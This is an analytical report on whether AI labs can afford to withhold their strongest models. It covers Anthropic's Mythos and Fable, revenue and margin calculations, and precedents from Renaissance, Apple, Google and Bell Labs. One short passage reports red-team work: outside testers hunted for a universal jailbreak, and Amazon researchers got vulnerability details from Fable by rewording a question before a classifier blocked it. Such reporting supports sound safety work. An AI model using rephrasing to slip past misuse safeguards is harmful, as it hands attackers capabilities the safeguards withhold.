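The government withdrew the order on June 30, and a license was "no longer required" to export either model, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable went back on sale the next day, after a 19-day absence.

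Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth then fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The timing doesn't fit Fable's withdrawal as the cause. Almost all of the withdrawal fell in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled, and Fable was back on sale on the first day of the third.

Anthropic took in about $2.9 billion during the 19 days Fable was withdrawn, assuming a run rate of about $55 billion, halfway between the May and July figures. If Fable would have supplied 11% of that revenue, the unconfirmed share reported in August, the withdrawal reduced sales by about $300 million, or less than 3% of the quarter's revenue. The real loss was probably smaller, because many customers could use Opus 4.8 instead. By comparison, Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's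 revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

Some customers were hit much harder than this average suggests. Dujmovic describes a lawsuit against the government by Legion LegalTech, a small software company whose Canadian developers were using Fable to build its product. The company claimed that losing access threatened its existence.

Anthropic may also have lost sales later because customers trusted it less. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" from measures like the June order. But large customers don't seem to have left in great numbers. In early April, more than 1,000 businesses were spending at least $1 million a year with Anthropic, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Surpasses $30 Billion as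 Enterprise Demand Accelerates*. Rijo reported that more than 1,900 customers had each brought in over $1 million in the twelve months to the end of September. That period includes the boom before the order, so the increase could hide some losses over the summer.

Investors were fairly calm. The price of futures tied to Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4% within minutes of the news, then more than recovered within days, according to Oninvest. The forecasting company FutureSearch reached a similar view in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Its median forecast for Anthropic's run rate in May 2027 was $93 billion both before and after the order. It reasoned that Claude Code, the fastest-growing product, ran on models that the order did not affect. It was more worried that a long dispute might delay the stock-market listing. The revenue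 forecast now looks too low, since Anthropic had already reached $81 billion by the end of October, but that doesn't change how little the order moved the forecast.

Dujmovic argues that these figures understate the danger of the withdrawal. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few companies depended on it. Turning off a model that customers had used for six months could cost far more, because they would have built products and working habits around it. On this argument, holding a model back before launch is cheaper than withdrawing it later.

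### OpenAI's two-week wait

The withheld model may have mattered more to OpenAI's sales. The company was earning about $2 billion a month early in the year, according to InterCapital, an annual run rate of about $24 billion. The run rate had risen only to about $28 billion by the end of June, but reached about $50 billion by the end of September, after the release of GPT-5.6.

If GPT-5.6 caused all of the growth after June, the two-week wait cost OpenAI about $850 million in sales. At GPT-5's gross margin, that is about $250 million in profit, close to the cost-of-delay formula's upper estimate of $300 million. These sales and profit figures probably overstate the loss, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on the same day as GPT-5.6 and released GPT-6 in September.

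OpenAI's wait was too short to show up in its quarterly results, but it is still a useful contrast with Anthropic, whose sales had been growing very fast without its best model. OpenAI's sales had not been growing as fast, and it had more to gain from releasing a new model.

After the June order against Anthropic, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might "think twice" about shipping its next model, for fear of losing billions of dollars in the same way. OpenAI doesn't seem to have hesitated for long. It was ready to release GPT-5.6 less than two weeks later, when the government asked it to wait.

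### Selling Fable while restricting Mythos

Anthropic split Fable from Mythos three days before the export order, so the order did not cause the split. Both use the same underlying model, with different safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable for signs of misuse. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like attempted distillation, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Approved organizations can use Mythos with some of these safeguards removed.

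Anthropic said at the launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the switch to Opus 4.8, and that Fable performed about as well as Mythos in those sessions. Most customers therefore had nearly everything Anthropic could sell them. The split shows how a lab can hold back a few dangerous abilities and sell the rest, but it is a poor test of whether a lab can stay in business without selling its best model.

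Anthropic has kept the arrangement. In September it put Fable 5.1 on general sale and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes programs that security teams and life scientists can apply to join. Security teams can also apply for stronger cyber abilities in Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so Anthropic now restricts some abilities of its cheaper models too.

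The safeguards have probably reduced Anthropic's sales. At launch, Fable passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones, which made it less useful to drug companies. Anthropic also began keeping all business customers' Fable traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks. Some businesses don't want a supplier to keep their data at all, and Mowshowitz listed data retention among the reasons for the weak third quarter. In September Anthropic added privacy protections for business users. Nobody has published an estimate of the sales lost to either the rerouting or the data retention.

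### Why Anthropic grew without its best model

Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring mainly because of coding tools. Claude Code's revenue had more than doubled between November 2025 and February, according to InterCapital, well before Anthropic announced Mythos. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggested that coding agents became good enough for much wider use when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Customers then took months to adopt them. You and Bye expected the labs' revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because so many potential users had not yet started.

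If that is right, Anthropic's growth in April and May came mostly from customers catching up with models that were already on sale. In a market where most customers had already adopted AI, a lab could not count on the same growth while holding back a better model.

Anthropic was also short of chips. When it launched Fable, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough capacity. It would have had even less capacity to serve Mythos in April, so it gave up less revenue by restricting the model than a lab with idle chips would have.

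Customers had few better alternatives. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone on April 23, but it was not clearly ahead of Anthropic's public models. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson wrote that Fable made both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 "feel small and dumb." Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reported that PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes estimated Opus 4.8 could cost less per completed task than rival models because it was right more often. While Fable was off sale in June, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so for a few weeks neither lab could use its newest model to take the other's customers.

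Publicity may also have helped, since news of a model that could find thousands of unknown security flaws might have persuaded companies to try the Claude models they could buy. If so, restricting Mythos brought in some of the revenue Anthropic earned during the restriction. But the percentage growth rate fell after the announcement, so any such effect was too small to stand out.

### Different reasons for waiting

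A lab that holds a model back for fear of misuse has a reason to stop waiting once its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic waited nine weeks between announcing Mythos and selling Fable. It released Fable with safeguards it knew were too broad, saying it wanted a safe release as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards." Waiting for more precise safeguards would have meant a better product and fewer customer complaints, but more weeks without sales.

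A delay caused by a chip shortage is different. It costs little and ends when the lab gets more capacity or the model becomes cheaper to run. A shortage may explain part of the delay to Mythos. Anthropic's deal to rent chips from SpaceX became public in May, a few weeks before Fable came out, and Fable cost 60% less per token than Mythos Preview.

The government ordered the withdrawal, so its length doesn't show how long a lab would choose to wait. Anthropic disputed the order's basis and worked to restore access from the start. Still, the episode shows that the company could lose its newest model for 19 days without obvious damage to its revenue, which matters if a future law requires delays of that length.

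Fear of distillation could justify a much longer wait, because rivals can copy a model's answers for as long as it is on sale. A lab that worried only about this might never release its best model, or might release it only once competitors had caught up. Anthropic instead sold Fable and tried to detect copying with classifiers. If the classifiers work well, distillation is a weaker reason to keep a model private, but outsiders can't tell how much copying the classifiers miss.

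### Was safety a cover for commercial motives?

Some people doubted that danger was the real reason for holding Mythos back. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes a theory that the model was too expensive to run with the chips Anthropic had, and that new computing deals made the June release possible. The timing fits, and Anthropic admitted that it lacked the capacity to give subscribers unlimited use of Fable. But Anthropic could have held Mythos back for both reasons.

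A more serious charge would be that Anthropic used safety to protect its prices. A model that few people can use is harder to distill, which makes it harder for rivals to undercut. Anthropic does treat distillation as a threat. It publicly says this is because competitors in authoritarian countries could copy Fable's abilities and release them without safeguards, but it would also profit from stopping them.

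Prices are evidence against the charge that Anthropic restricted access to keep prices high. Mythos Preview cost $25 and $125 in April, Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50 in June, and Mythos 5.2 started at $8 and $40 in November. The price fell by more than two-thirds in seven months while access was still restricted. Anthropic may still have wanted to protect the prices of its other models from cheap copies, but these figures can't confirm that or rule it out.

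Anthropic answered that the first Mythos model could help attackers, and that the company had always hoped to offer the same abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. Before the June launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which is one method of bypassing the safeguards on a wide range of requests. They did not find one, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards it. Thompson, who often writes about the labs' commercial strategies, accepted that the cautious rollout was justified.

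The argument resumed when Amazon researchers reportedly found that they could get information about software flaws from Fable by rewording a question. According to Fortune, they took the finding to the White House, although Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI czar, said that Anthropic had "refused to fix" the problem, FutureSearch reported. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen turned up only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. Before Fable returned, Anthropic nevertheless added a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time.

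Critics can also point out that Anthropic ended the restriction, by launching Fable, just over a week after it confidentially filed for its stock-market listing. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* called the moment "carefully calibrated for maximum commercial impact." A new flagship certainly helps a company about to sell shares, but Anthropic hardly needed Fable to interest investors, because its run rate had already more than quintupled since the start of the year.

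### How much longer could a lab wait?

The Mythos restriction lasted 63 days from the announcement, or about 114 days from the estimated end of training. A lab can evidently withhold its best model for that long and still grow very fast, if the models it sells are among the best available and demand is growing. The other episodes were too short to show what happens when a lab withholds a model for longer.

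Holding back a model for a year would be much harder. OpenAI replaced its flagship every 68 days on average in 2026, so a lab that waited a year would face about five new OpenAI flagships. It would have to keep improving its public models to match them, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. If it didn't, even open-weight models would probably overtake its public models within about four months.

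Anthropic's slow growth in August and September gives some idea of the risk. Fable was on general sale in both months, but it faced strong competition from GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6.

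## Could sales of weaker models pay for a withheld frontier?

Anthropic kept growing while it held Mythos back for two months in the spring of 2026. To keep a model private for years, a lab would need its weaker models to earn enough to cover its other costs, including research on the private one. Given its 2026 accounts, Anthropic could have done this if it lost no more than about 10% to 20% of its sales. OpenAI could not have, because it lost money even with its best models on sale.

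### The break-even condition

The calculation needs five quantities:

- R is the revenue the lab would earn with its best model on sale.
- x is the share of that revenue it loses by selling only weaker models.
- g is its gross margin.
- D is its research spending, including the cost of running the private model for its own work.
- O is all its other costs, such as sales and administration.

The plan pays for itself when:

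g(1 − x)R ≥ D + O

The left side is the gross profit that remains after the lost sales. Solving for x gives the largest loss the lab can bear:

x ≤ 1 − (D + O) / gR

The share of its sales a lab can lose without making an operating loss equals its operating profit divided by its gross profit, both measured with all its models on sale. A lab with $100 of gross profit and $80 of research and other costs can lose a fifth of its sales. A lab that already makes an operating loss can't afford to lose any.

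The limit becomes operating profit divided by revenue if serving costs don't fall in proportion to sales, either because the lab still has to pay for the chips or because it moves them to research. A company with income from outside AI, such as Google, can add that income to the left side.

### What Anthropic spends

The figures reported for Anthropic's first half of 2026 seem to contradict each other. Kahn reported that Anthropic earned more than two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing. But he also gave revenue of $16.28 billion, a cost of $2.4 billion for serving customers, and $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure for research, which works out to about $1.35 for every dollar.

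In *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, Franzen (2026) breaks down Anthropic's costs by type and puts all computing and infrastructure at $8.95 billion, so research computing alone can't have cost $9.7 billion. The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research budget, including researchers' pay.

| By purpose | First half of 2026 | By type | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $2.4 billion | Computing and infrastructure | $8.95 billion |
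| Research and development | $9.7 billion | Staff | $3.15 billion |
| Everything else | $4.9 billion | Sales, marketing and partnerships | $3.17 billion |
| | | Everything else | $1.7 billion |
| Total | $17.0 billion | Total | $17.0 billion |

The "everything else" figures are the total minus the other costs. If the $2.4 billion was all computing, about $6.5 billion of computing was left for research, so Anthropic spent nearly three times as much on research computing as on serving customers, rather than the four times implied by Kahn's figures.

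The claim of two dollars of revenue per dollar of computing is true only of the second quarter. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, divided that quarter's revenue of $11.6 billion by computing costs of $5.6 billion to get 2.08. Over the first half of the year, the ratio was about 1.8. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that it fell from its second-quarter level to 1.72 in the third quarter, and cautions that the ratio is not a gross margin, because the computing costs include research.

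Kahn's figures imply a gross margin of about 85%, which matches the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Earlier estimates were lower. PitchBook had inferred about 44% from data on Anthropic's computing, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated over 70%, according to Galileo Research (2026). If 85% still held in the third quarter, Anthropic's gross profit was about $4.8 billion a month. A delayed release would then cost it nearly twice as much as it would at a 44% margin.

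The 85% margin may be too high, because Anthropic's sales and partnerships spending could include some costs that rise with sales, such as payments to the cloud companies that resell its models. If all $3.17 billion of that spending varied with sales, the margin would be about 66%.

### How much Anthropic could afford to lose

Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion in the first half. That figure excludes some non-cash donations and $2.2 billion of stock-based pay, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. It is the better measure of whether Anthropic could pay its bills, because paying staff in shares dilutes the other shareholders but doesn't use up cash. With these costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million, so by strict accounting it could not have afforded to lose any sales.

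The last two columns of the table use the adjusted profit and assume a gross margin of 85% throughout.

| Period in 2026 | Reported operating profit | Adjusted operating profit | Bearable loss of sales if computing bills are fixed | Bearable loss if serving costs fall too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | –$0.69 billion | $1.62 billion | 10% | 12% |
| Second quarter | $0.97 billion | $2.2 billion | 19% | 22% |
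| Third quarter | –$0.57 billion | $2.5 billion | 15% | 18% |

The uncertainty about Anthropic's margin has a fairly small effect here. At the 66% margin, the limit for the first half would be 15% instead of 12%.

How much revenue Anthropic would lose depends on how its customers pay. About four-fifths of its revenue comes from customers who pay by use, and the rest from subscribers. Suppose a lab that sells a slightly inferior model loses a quarter of its pay-by-use sales but only 5% of its subscription sales. Anthropic would then lose about 21% of its revenue, which is near or above every limit in the table. OpenAI earns about half its revenue from consumers and advertisers. If that half fell by 5%, like subscriptions, and its business revenue fell by a quarter, like pay-by-use sales, OpenAI would lose about 15%.

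Those loss rates are invented, but a loss of about a fifth is plausible, because OpenAI had a shortfall of that size two months after it fell behind its rivals. If Anthropic's public models stayed as good as its rivals' best, the company could lose much less.

Anthropic could also save money by doing less research. If it had lost 30% of its sales in the first half, it would have needed to cut about $2.5 billion, roughly a quarter of its research budget. In the third quarter, it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which Nolan identified as the main reason its adjusted margin fell. Without that spending, it could have lost over 40% of its sales and still broken even, but it would have had only about half its computing budget left for research and customers together. A lab that keeps its best model private to speed up its research would gain little by giving up that much computing.

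### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 came from revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to accounts that Cape Fear Advisors described as reported rather than officially filed. Combining these with Sevilla and colleagues' estimates of $8.8 billion for inference and $15 billion for research gives a rough budget:

- Gross profit, gR, was about $4.3 billion, a margin of 33%.
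- Research, D, was $15 billion.
- Other costs, O, were about $10.2 billion.

OpenAI's gross profit covered a sixth of its research and other costs. The estimated split of its spending may be wrong, but a different split of the same total would still leave a loss.

Holding back a model would therefore add to a loss that investors already cover. At a run rate of $50 billion, OpenAI would lose $10 billion a year in revenue if its sales fell by a fifth. Its gross profit would fall by about $3 billion at a 30% margin, or by the full $10 billion if it kept paying for the same chips. If it otherwise kept burning cash at its 2026 rate of $45 billion a year, its $130 billion would last between 2.4 and 2.7 years instead of 2.9.

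OpenAI could survive that, but it might find it harder to raise more money. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers conducted in August and September 2025. One of them, a startup founder, argued that "holding a model back is expensive" because labs have to raise billions of dollars every year and show investors that revenue is growing.

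### When the large bills arrive

Anthropic's commitments average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030. An analyst quoted by Morningstar said a run rate of $65 billion was a third of what Anthropic had projected for 2028, which implies a projection of about $195 billion.

Suppose Anthropic's sales reach that figure, and its non-computing costs, excluding stock-based pay, are a fifth of sales, or $39 billion. Those costs were about 27% of sales in the third quarter of 2026, but the share has been falling. Adding $117 billion for computing brings total costs to $156 billion, so Anthropic could lose 20% of its sales and still break even. If sales reached only $156 billion with its best model on sale and costs were the same, any drop in sales would cause a loss.

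Cash could cover the shortfall for some time. If Anthropic lost half of the projected $195 billion, it would be short by about $58 billion a year. The $212 billion it had after its stock-market listing would cover that for more than three and a half years, if the money were still unspent. But Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing than it has signed for so far, and each new contract raises the revenue it needs to break even.

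OpenAI's training bill looks harder to cover in later years. According to Galileo Research, leaked financial documents projected that OpenAI would spend $121 billion on training in 2028, while Anthropic's training costs would peak at about $30 billion. If OpenAI's revenue grew at a steady rate from $36 billion in 2026 to the $350 billion it expects in 2030, revenue would reach about $112 billion in 2028. That would not cover the training even if serving customers cost nothing.

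These projections are second-hand and may be out of date. Anthropic's total computing costs were already running at $39 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so a $30 billion peak for training alone now looks low.

By 2030, OpenAI might be able to afford to withhold a model. If other costs took a fifth of its $350 billion in sales, it would have $280 billion left for computing. It plans to spend an average of $171 billion a year on computing from 2026 to 2030, and at that level it could lose about 31% of its sales and still cover its costs. But its computing bill in 2030 will probably be well above that average, and if it reached $280 billion, OpenAI couldn't afford to lose any sales.

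### Why fast growth makes it harder

A lab whose computing has stopped growing can pay for a lot of research out of sales. With a 50% gross margin, each dollar it spends on serving customers brings in two dollars, leaving one for research. If it has no other costs, it can spend half its computing budget on research and cover the whole budget from sales.

Growth upsets this balance because a lab has to develop next year's model using this year's revenue. Suppose a lab's computing triples every year, and it wants to use as much for research this year as it will use to serve customers next year. If half of next year's computing will serve customers, this year's research would need 1.5 times all the computing the lab has now.

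The lab could instead use more than half of its own chips for research and serve some of its customers from cloud companies' chips, at a lower margin. If its computing grows by a factor of k each year and the split between research and customers stays the same, research has to get k times as much as customers. When computing triples each year, customers get a quarter of it, and the lab needs a 75% gross margin to break even before any other costs. When it doubles, customers get a third, and the lab needs 67%.

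Other costs raise these figures. If they take a share o of revenue, the largest bearable loss is:

x ≤ 1 − [k(1 − g) + o] / g

The table uses this formula with other costs set at a quarter of revenue. "None" means the lab would lose money even with its best model on sale.

| Gross margin | Computing stays the same | Computing doubles each year | Computing triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | None | None |
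| 70% | 21% | None | None |
| 85% | 53% | 35% | 18% |

The simple version of the argument leaves out the cost of staff. In the 50% row, sales from half of the computing can pay for the other half, but then nothing is left to pay staff.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's split of its computing was close to what the formula gives for a lab that expects to nearly triple its computing each year. Its growth may be slower from now on. 22V Research (2026) estimated from the company's deals that its capacity would grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade, or about 70% to 100% a year. At that pace, Anthropic could spare about a third of its sales or slightly more with an 85% margin, but little or nothing with a 70% margin.

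### How a private model can improve the public ones

A lab can use a withheld model to help keep its customers, which reduces x. The most direct way is to distill the private model into a smaller one for sale. The lab has an advantage over outsiders who try to copy its models, because it can use the private model's full reasoning and the probability it gives each possible next token. It can also run as many queries as it can afford without being blocked.

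One researcher told Field and colleagues that he expected labs to withhold their largest models, because serving them would be uneconomical and rivals could distill them. He thought labs would instead distill these models into "their cheaper models that they do inference on." This is one person's prediction, but labs already sell cheap models that come close to their flagships. If Anthropic had kept Fable private, it could still have sold something like Opus 5.5.

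The smaller model is also cheaper to run, which raises the margin, g. For Anthropic, a rise in g from 85% to 90% would have increased the bearable loss in the first half from 12% to 16%. OpenAI has more to gain because serving customers takes up so much of its revenue. Raising its margin from 30% to 50% would add $10 billion a year to its gross profit at its current run rate.

A private model can also improve training data. It can write practice problems, check the solutions and grade a smaller model's attempts, so the smaller model improves without directly copying the private model's answers. If the private model also does some of the researchers' work, the lab can develop its next public model for less, which lowers D.

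Finally, the lab can use the private model to build what it sells. Customers may prefer a slightly weaker model with better tools, and a strong coding model can write and test those tools quickly. The private model can also help cut costs. Sacra cites a report that Anthropic's 15-person chip team was using Claude for engineering and design work, though the report did not include an estimate of the time saved.

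A lab that builds its own products can lose customers who sell something similar. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, according to Forbes reporting cited by Sacra. The lab still gains if it earns more from the new product than it loses from such customers.

### What could go wrong

These benefits depend on what rivals do. If rivals keep releasing their best models, the lab has to improve its public models at the same pace, and x grows whenever the lab falls behind.

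Losing a few large customers could also use up most of the revenue loss Anthropic can afford. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. Removing them all would use up about half of the 12% revenue loss it could have borne in the first half of the year, even if no customer left for a better model.

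Distillation also has a drawback, because rivals can distill the public model in turn. The better that model is, the less the lab keeps to itself. A weaker one gives less away but loses more customers. The plan works best for abilities that matter in research but that most customers don't need. For instance, a lab might sell a model that handles ordinary programming and keep the one that can run a month-long research project.

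Falling behind may also force a lab to cut its prices, which reduces profit more than losing the same revenue through lower usage. Suppose a lab has $100 in revenue and spends $70 on serving customers, a gross margin close to OpenAI's while GPT-5 was its flagship. If customers use its models 20% less, its serving costs fall to $56 and its gross profit falls from $30 to $24. If it cuts prices by 20% and usage stays the same, it still spends $70, and its gross profit falls to $10.

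With an 85% margin, the two kinds of loss are much closer in size, leaving gross profit of $68 and $65 instead of $85. But a margin that high gives rivals room to undercut. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected OpenAI to price its models against Anthropic's margin now that the figures are public. Cutting prices is difficult for OpenAI while it is losing money, but its investors may accept a larger loss if it wins customers.

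### When the plan works

The table gives rough conditions for keeping a model private for a year or more. A good condition can make up for a bad one. For example, plenty of cash can cover fast-growing bills for a few years. With revenue flat and bills growing, Anthropic's cash in late 2026 fits the "works" column and OpenAI's fits the "strains" column. The cutoffs for bills assume that other costs take a quarter of revenue.

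| Condition | Works | Strains | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of lead | The private model is so far ahead that a distilled version matches rivals' best | The public models fall a month or two behind | The public models fall behind open-weight ones too, about four months behind the frontier |
| Rivals' behavior | They also hold models back, or lack the chips to serve more customers | They release their best models but keep prices steady | They release their best models and cut prices |
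| Growth of bills | Computing doubles each year or grows more slowly, with an 85% margin | Computing triples each year, with an 85% margin | Computing doubles or triples each year, with a margin of 70% or less |
| Cash | Covers more than three years of losses | Covers one to three years of losses, and investors are still willing to add more | Covers less than a year, or the lab is about to miss a revenue target that its funding depends on |

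## Which firms have paid for secret research out of mature products?

A lab that sells only AI needs high margins and slow-growing bills to keep a model private for years. Companies with an older, profitable product have found it easier to keep research secret. The table lists six projects that a company kept, or might have kept, from outsiders while other income covered its costs. Except for the Renaissance estimate, each research figure covers the whole company.

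| Project | What paid for it | Research spending | Time withheld | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance's trading models | Trading profits and clients' fees | Perhaps 4% of the main fund's profit before fees | Since 1988 | Nothing so far |
| Apple's iPhone | iPods and Macs | $712 million in 2006, 3.7% of revenue | Over two years | Apple's announcement |
| Google's TPU chip | Search advertising | $12.3 billion in 2015, 16% of revenue | About three years | Google's announcement |
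| Google's LaMDA chatbot | Search advertising | $31.6 billion in 2021, 12% of revenue | 22 months after its announcement | ChatGPT |
| Bell Labs' transistor | Telephone charges | $2 billion a year in the early 1980s, about 3% of revenue | About six months | Patents and a public announcement |
| Xerox PARC's personal computer | Copiers | Small next to copier profits | Never very secret | Visitors, publications and departing staff |

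### Renaissance Technologies

Renaissance, an investment firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, uses computers to search for patterns in market prices and trade on them. Its best fund, Medallion, opened in 1988 with outside clients. Simons stopped taking new money from them in 1993 and removed the last of them in 2005, leaving only employees as investors, according to Fortune (2024). The fund returned almost 40% a year after fees between 1988 and 2023.

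In August 2005 Renaissance opened another fund, RIEF, for outside institutions. Bloomberg reported that RIEF had returned 12.8% a year by September 2007, while Medallion had returned 38.5% a year from the end of 1989 through 2006. The gap was wider in 2009, when Medallion gained 41% and RIEF lost money for the third year running, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund rises 41% in 2009, RIEF falls* (2010).

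Renaissance did not need RIEF to pay for Medallion, which had been making money for 17 years before RIEF existed, so the two funds are only partly like a lab that sells weaker models and keeps its best one. Medallion charged its investors 5% of assets and 44% of profits, so a 41% return after fees implies about 78% before them. On a fund of $9 billion, that is about $7 billion in a year. If each of Renaissance's roughly 300 employees cost $1 million a year in salary, data and computers, the total was $300 million, or about 4% of Medallion's profit.

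At that price, the weaker funds alone could almost have paid for the research. Renaissance managed $35.4 billion in September 2007. If $26 billion of that was in these outsiders' funds, a 1% fee would have brought in $260 million a year.

Renaissance also lost little by turning clients away. The Wealth Advisor explained that if Medallion invested too much, its own trades would move prices and reduce its returns. Outside money would have displaced money that employees wanted to invest. Rivals who learned the method would have competed for the same trades, so Renaissance guarded it closely and sued two researchers who left for a competitor. In BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box*, a former investor said the firm had "managed to fend off copycats" for years.

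The outside investors eventually objected to weak results. The Wealth Advisor reported that they withdrew, or asked to withdraw, about $11 billion in the roughly seven months to June 2021. Medallion did not need their money, but a lab whose weaker models pay for its research would be in much more trouble if customers left at that rate.

### Apple's iPhone

Apple started developing the iPhone around 2004. In its 2006 financial year, iPod and Mac sales made up 78% of its $19.3 billion in revenue. Fred Vogelstein of *Wired* later put the cost of developing the phone at about $150 million, roughly a tenth of what Apple spent on research in those years.

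The iPod gave Apple both the money and a reason to build the iPhone. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, feared that people would stop buying music players once their phones could play music well enough. He announced the iPhone in January 2007, nearly six months before it went on sale, because it needed approval from the US communications regulator and he did not want a public filing to reveal it first.

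Apple always meant to sell the iPhone, and it earned nothing from the phone while it was secret. The secrecy lost Apple few sales, because the phone was barely working when Jobs showed it. The iPhone is therefore a good precedent for a lab that spends two years building a product while its older products fund the work, but a poor one for a lab with a finished model, which gives up possible sales every month it waits.

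### Google's TPU and LaMDA

Google's chip project is a closer match, because Google used the chip heavily before announcing it. According to Tom's Hardware, engineers considered a special chip for machine learning in 2006 but decided Google did too little machine learning to justify the cost. In 2013 they realized the growing use of neural networks could force Google to double its data centers, and made the chip a priority.

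In May 2016, Jouppi's *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* revealed that Google had been running its own machine learning chips in its data centers for more than a year, in what Jouppi called a "stealthy project." The chips did about ten times as much machine learning per watt as the alternatives, which Jouppi compared to skipping seven years of progress in chips. Google had used them to rank search results, improve its maps, and run AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. It published detailed measurements only in April 2017, in Jouppi's *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip*.

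The chip saved Google money from the first day, without any outside customers. Search advertising would have paid for it anyway, since advertising made up about 90% of Google's $75 billion in revenue in 2015. Google revealed the chip voluntarily because it wanted developers to use its software and cloud services, and it soon began offering TPUs to cloud customers. Internal use had already paid for the chip, but selling access later brought in much more money.

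Google fared worse with LaMDA, a language model that could hold a conversation on almost any subject. It withheld the product but made the research public, announcing the model in May 2021 and publishing a paper about it in January 2022. In August 2022 Google began letting a limited number of people try a restricted demonstration. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and in March 2023 Google opened access to Bard, which ran on a small version of LaMDA.

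Google could easily delay releasing its chatbot, LaMDA, because Search was extremely profitable and no rival offered a chatbot that people wanted to use every day. Executives told staff in December 2022 that mistakes by a chatbot would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. But LaMDA earned Google very little while it was unreleased, so Google had little reason to keep holding it back once OpenAI had shown how many people wanted a chatbot.

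The delay hurt Google in ways that did not show up in advertising revenue. Two of the engineers behind LaMDA, frustrated that Google would not release it, left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought them back. ChatGPT also became the chatbot most people knew. Google has since largely caught up. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

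### Bell Labs

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system as a regulated monopoly until 1984. AT&T could add a "research tax" to every phone call, as MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* put it. The tax came to a few pennies of each dollar spent on toll calls, according to Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*. By the early 1980s this money supported about 25,000 staff and a $2 billion annual budget, according to The Wall Street Journal's *What Legendary R&D Organization Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026).

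Bell Labs usually didn't keep its inventions secret for long, though its funding was secure enough that it could have. Its researchers invented the transistor in December 1947, and AT&T announced it in June 1948, after filing for patents. A patent gives the owner a temporary monopoly on an invention in exchange for publishing how it works, so a company that relies on patents can't keep those inventions secret.

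In late 1951 Bell began selling $25,000 licenses to make transistors. The following April, more than 100 people from 40 paying companies came to a nine-day course on the technology, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. Bell expected to benefit from other companies' improvements. According to PBS, Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, also wanted to show that Bell shared its inventions willingly, because the government had sued AT&T in 1949 for monopolizing telephone equipment.

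The 1956 consent decree that settled that case went much further. AT&T had to license its existing patents for free and later ones for reasonable royalties, and stay out of industries other than telecommunications. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted 7,820 patents that became free to use. Over the next five years, other companies' patents cited them 17% more often than they otherwise would have. Young and small companies, along with individual inventors, accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase.

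Free patents may matter less than teaching people how to use them. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger found in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* that inventors made far more use of the transistor once Bell combined licensing with its courses in 1952. A later cut in royalties made no further difference. An AI lab could likewise publish a paper about its best model and still keep most of its practical advantage, as long as its staff stayed.

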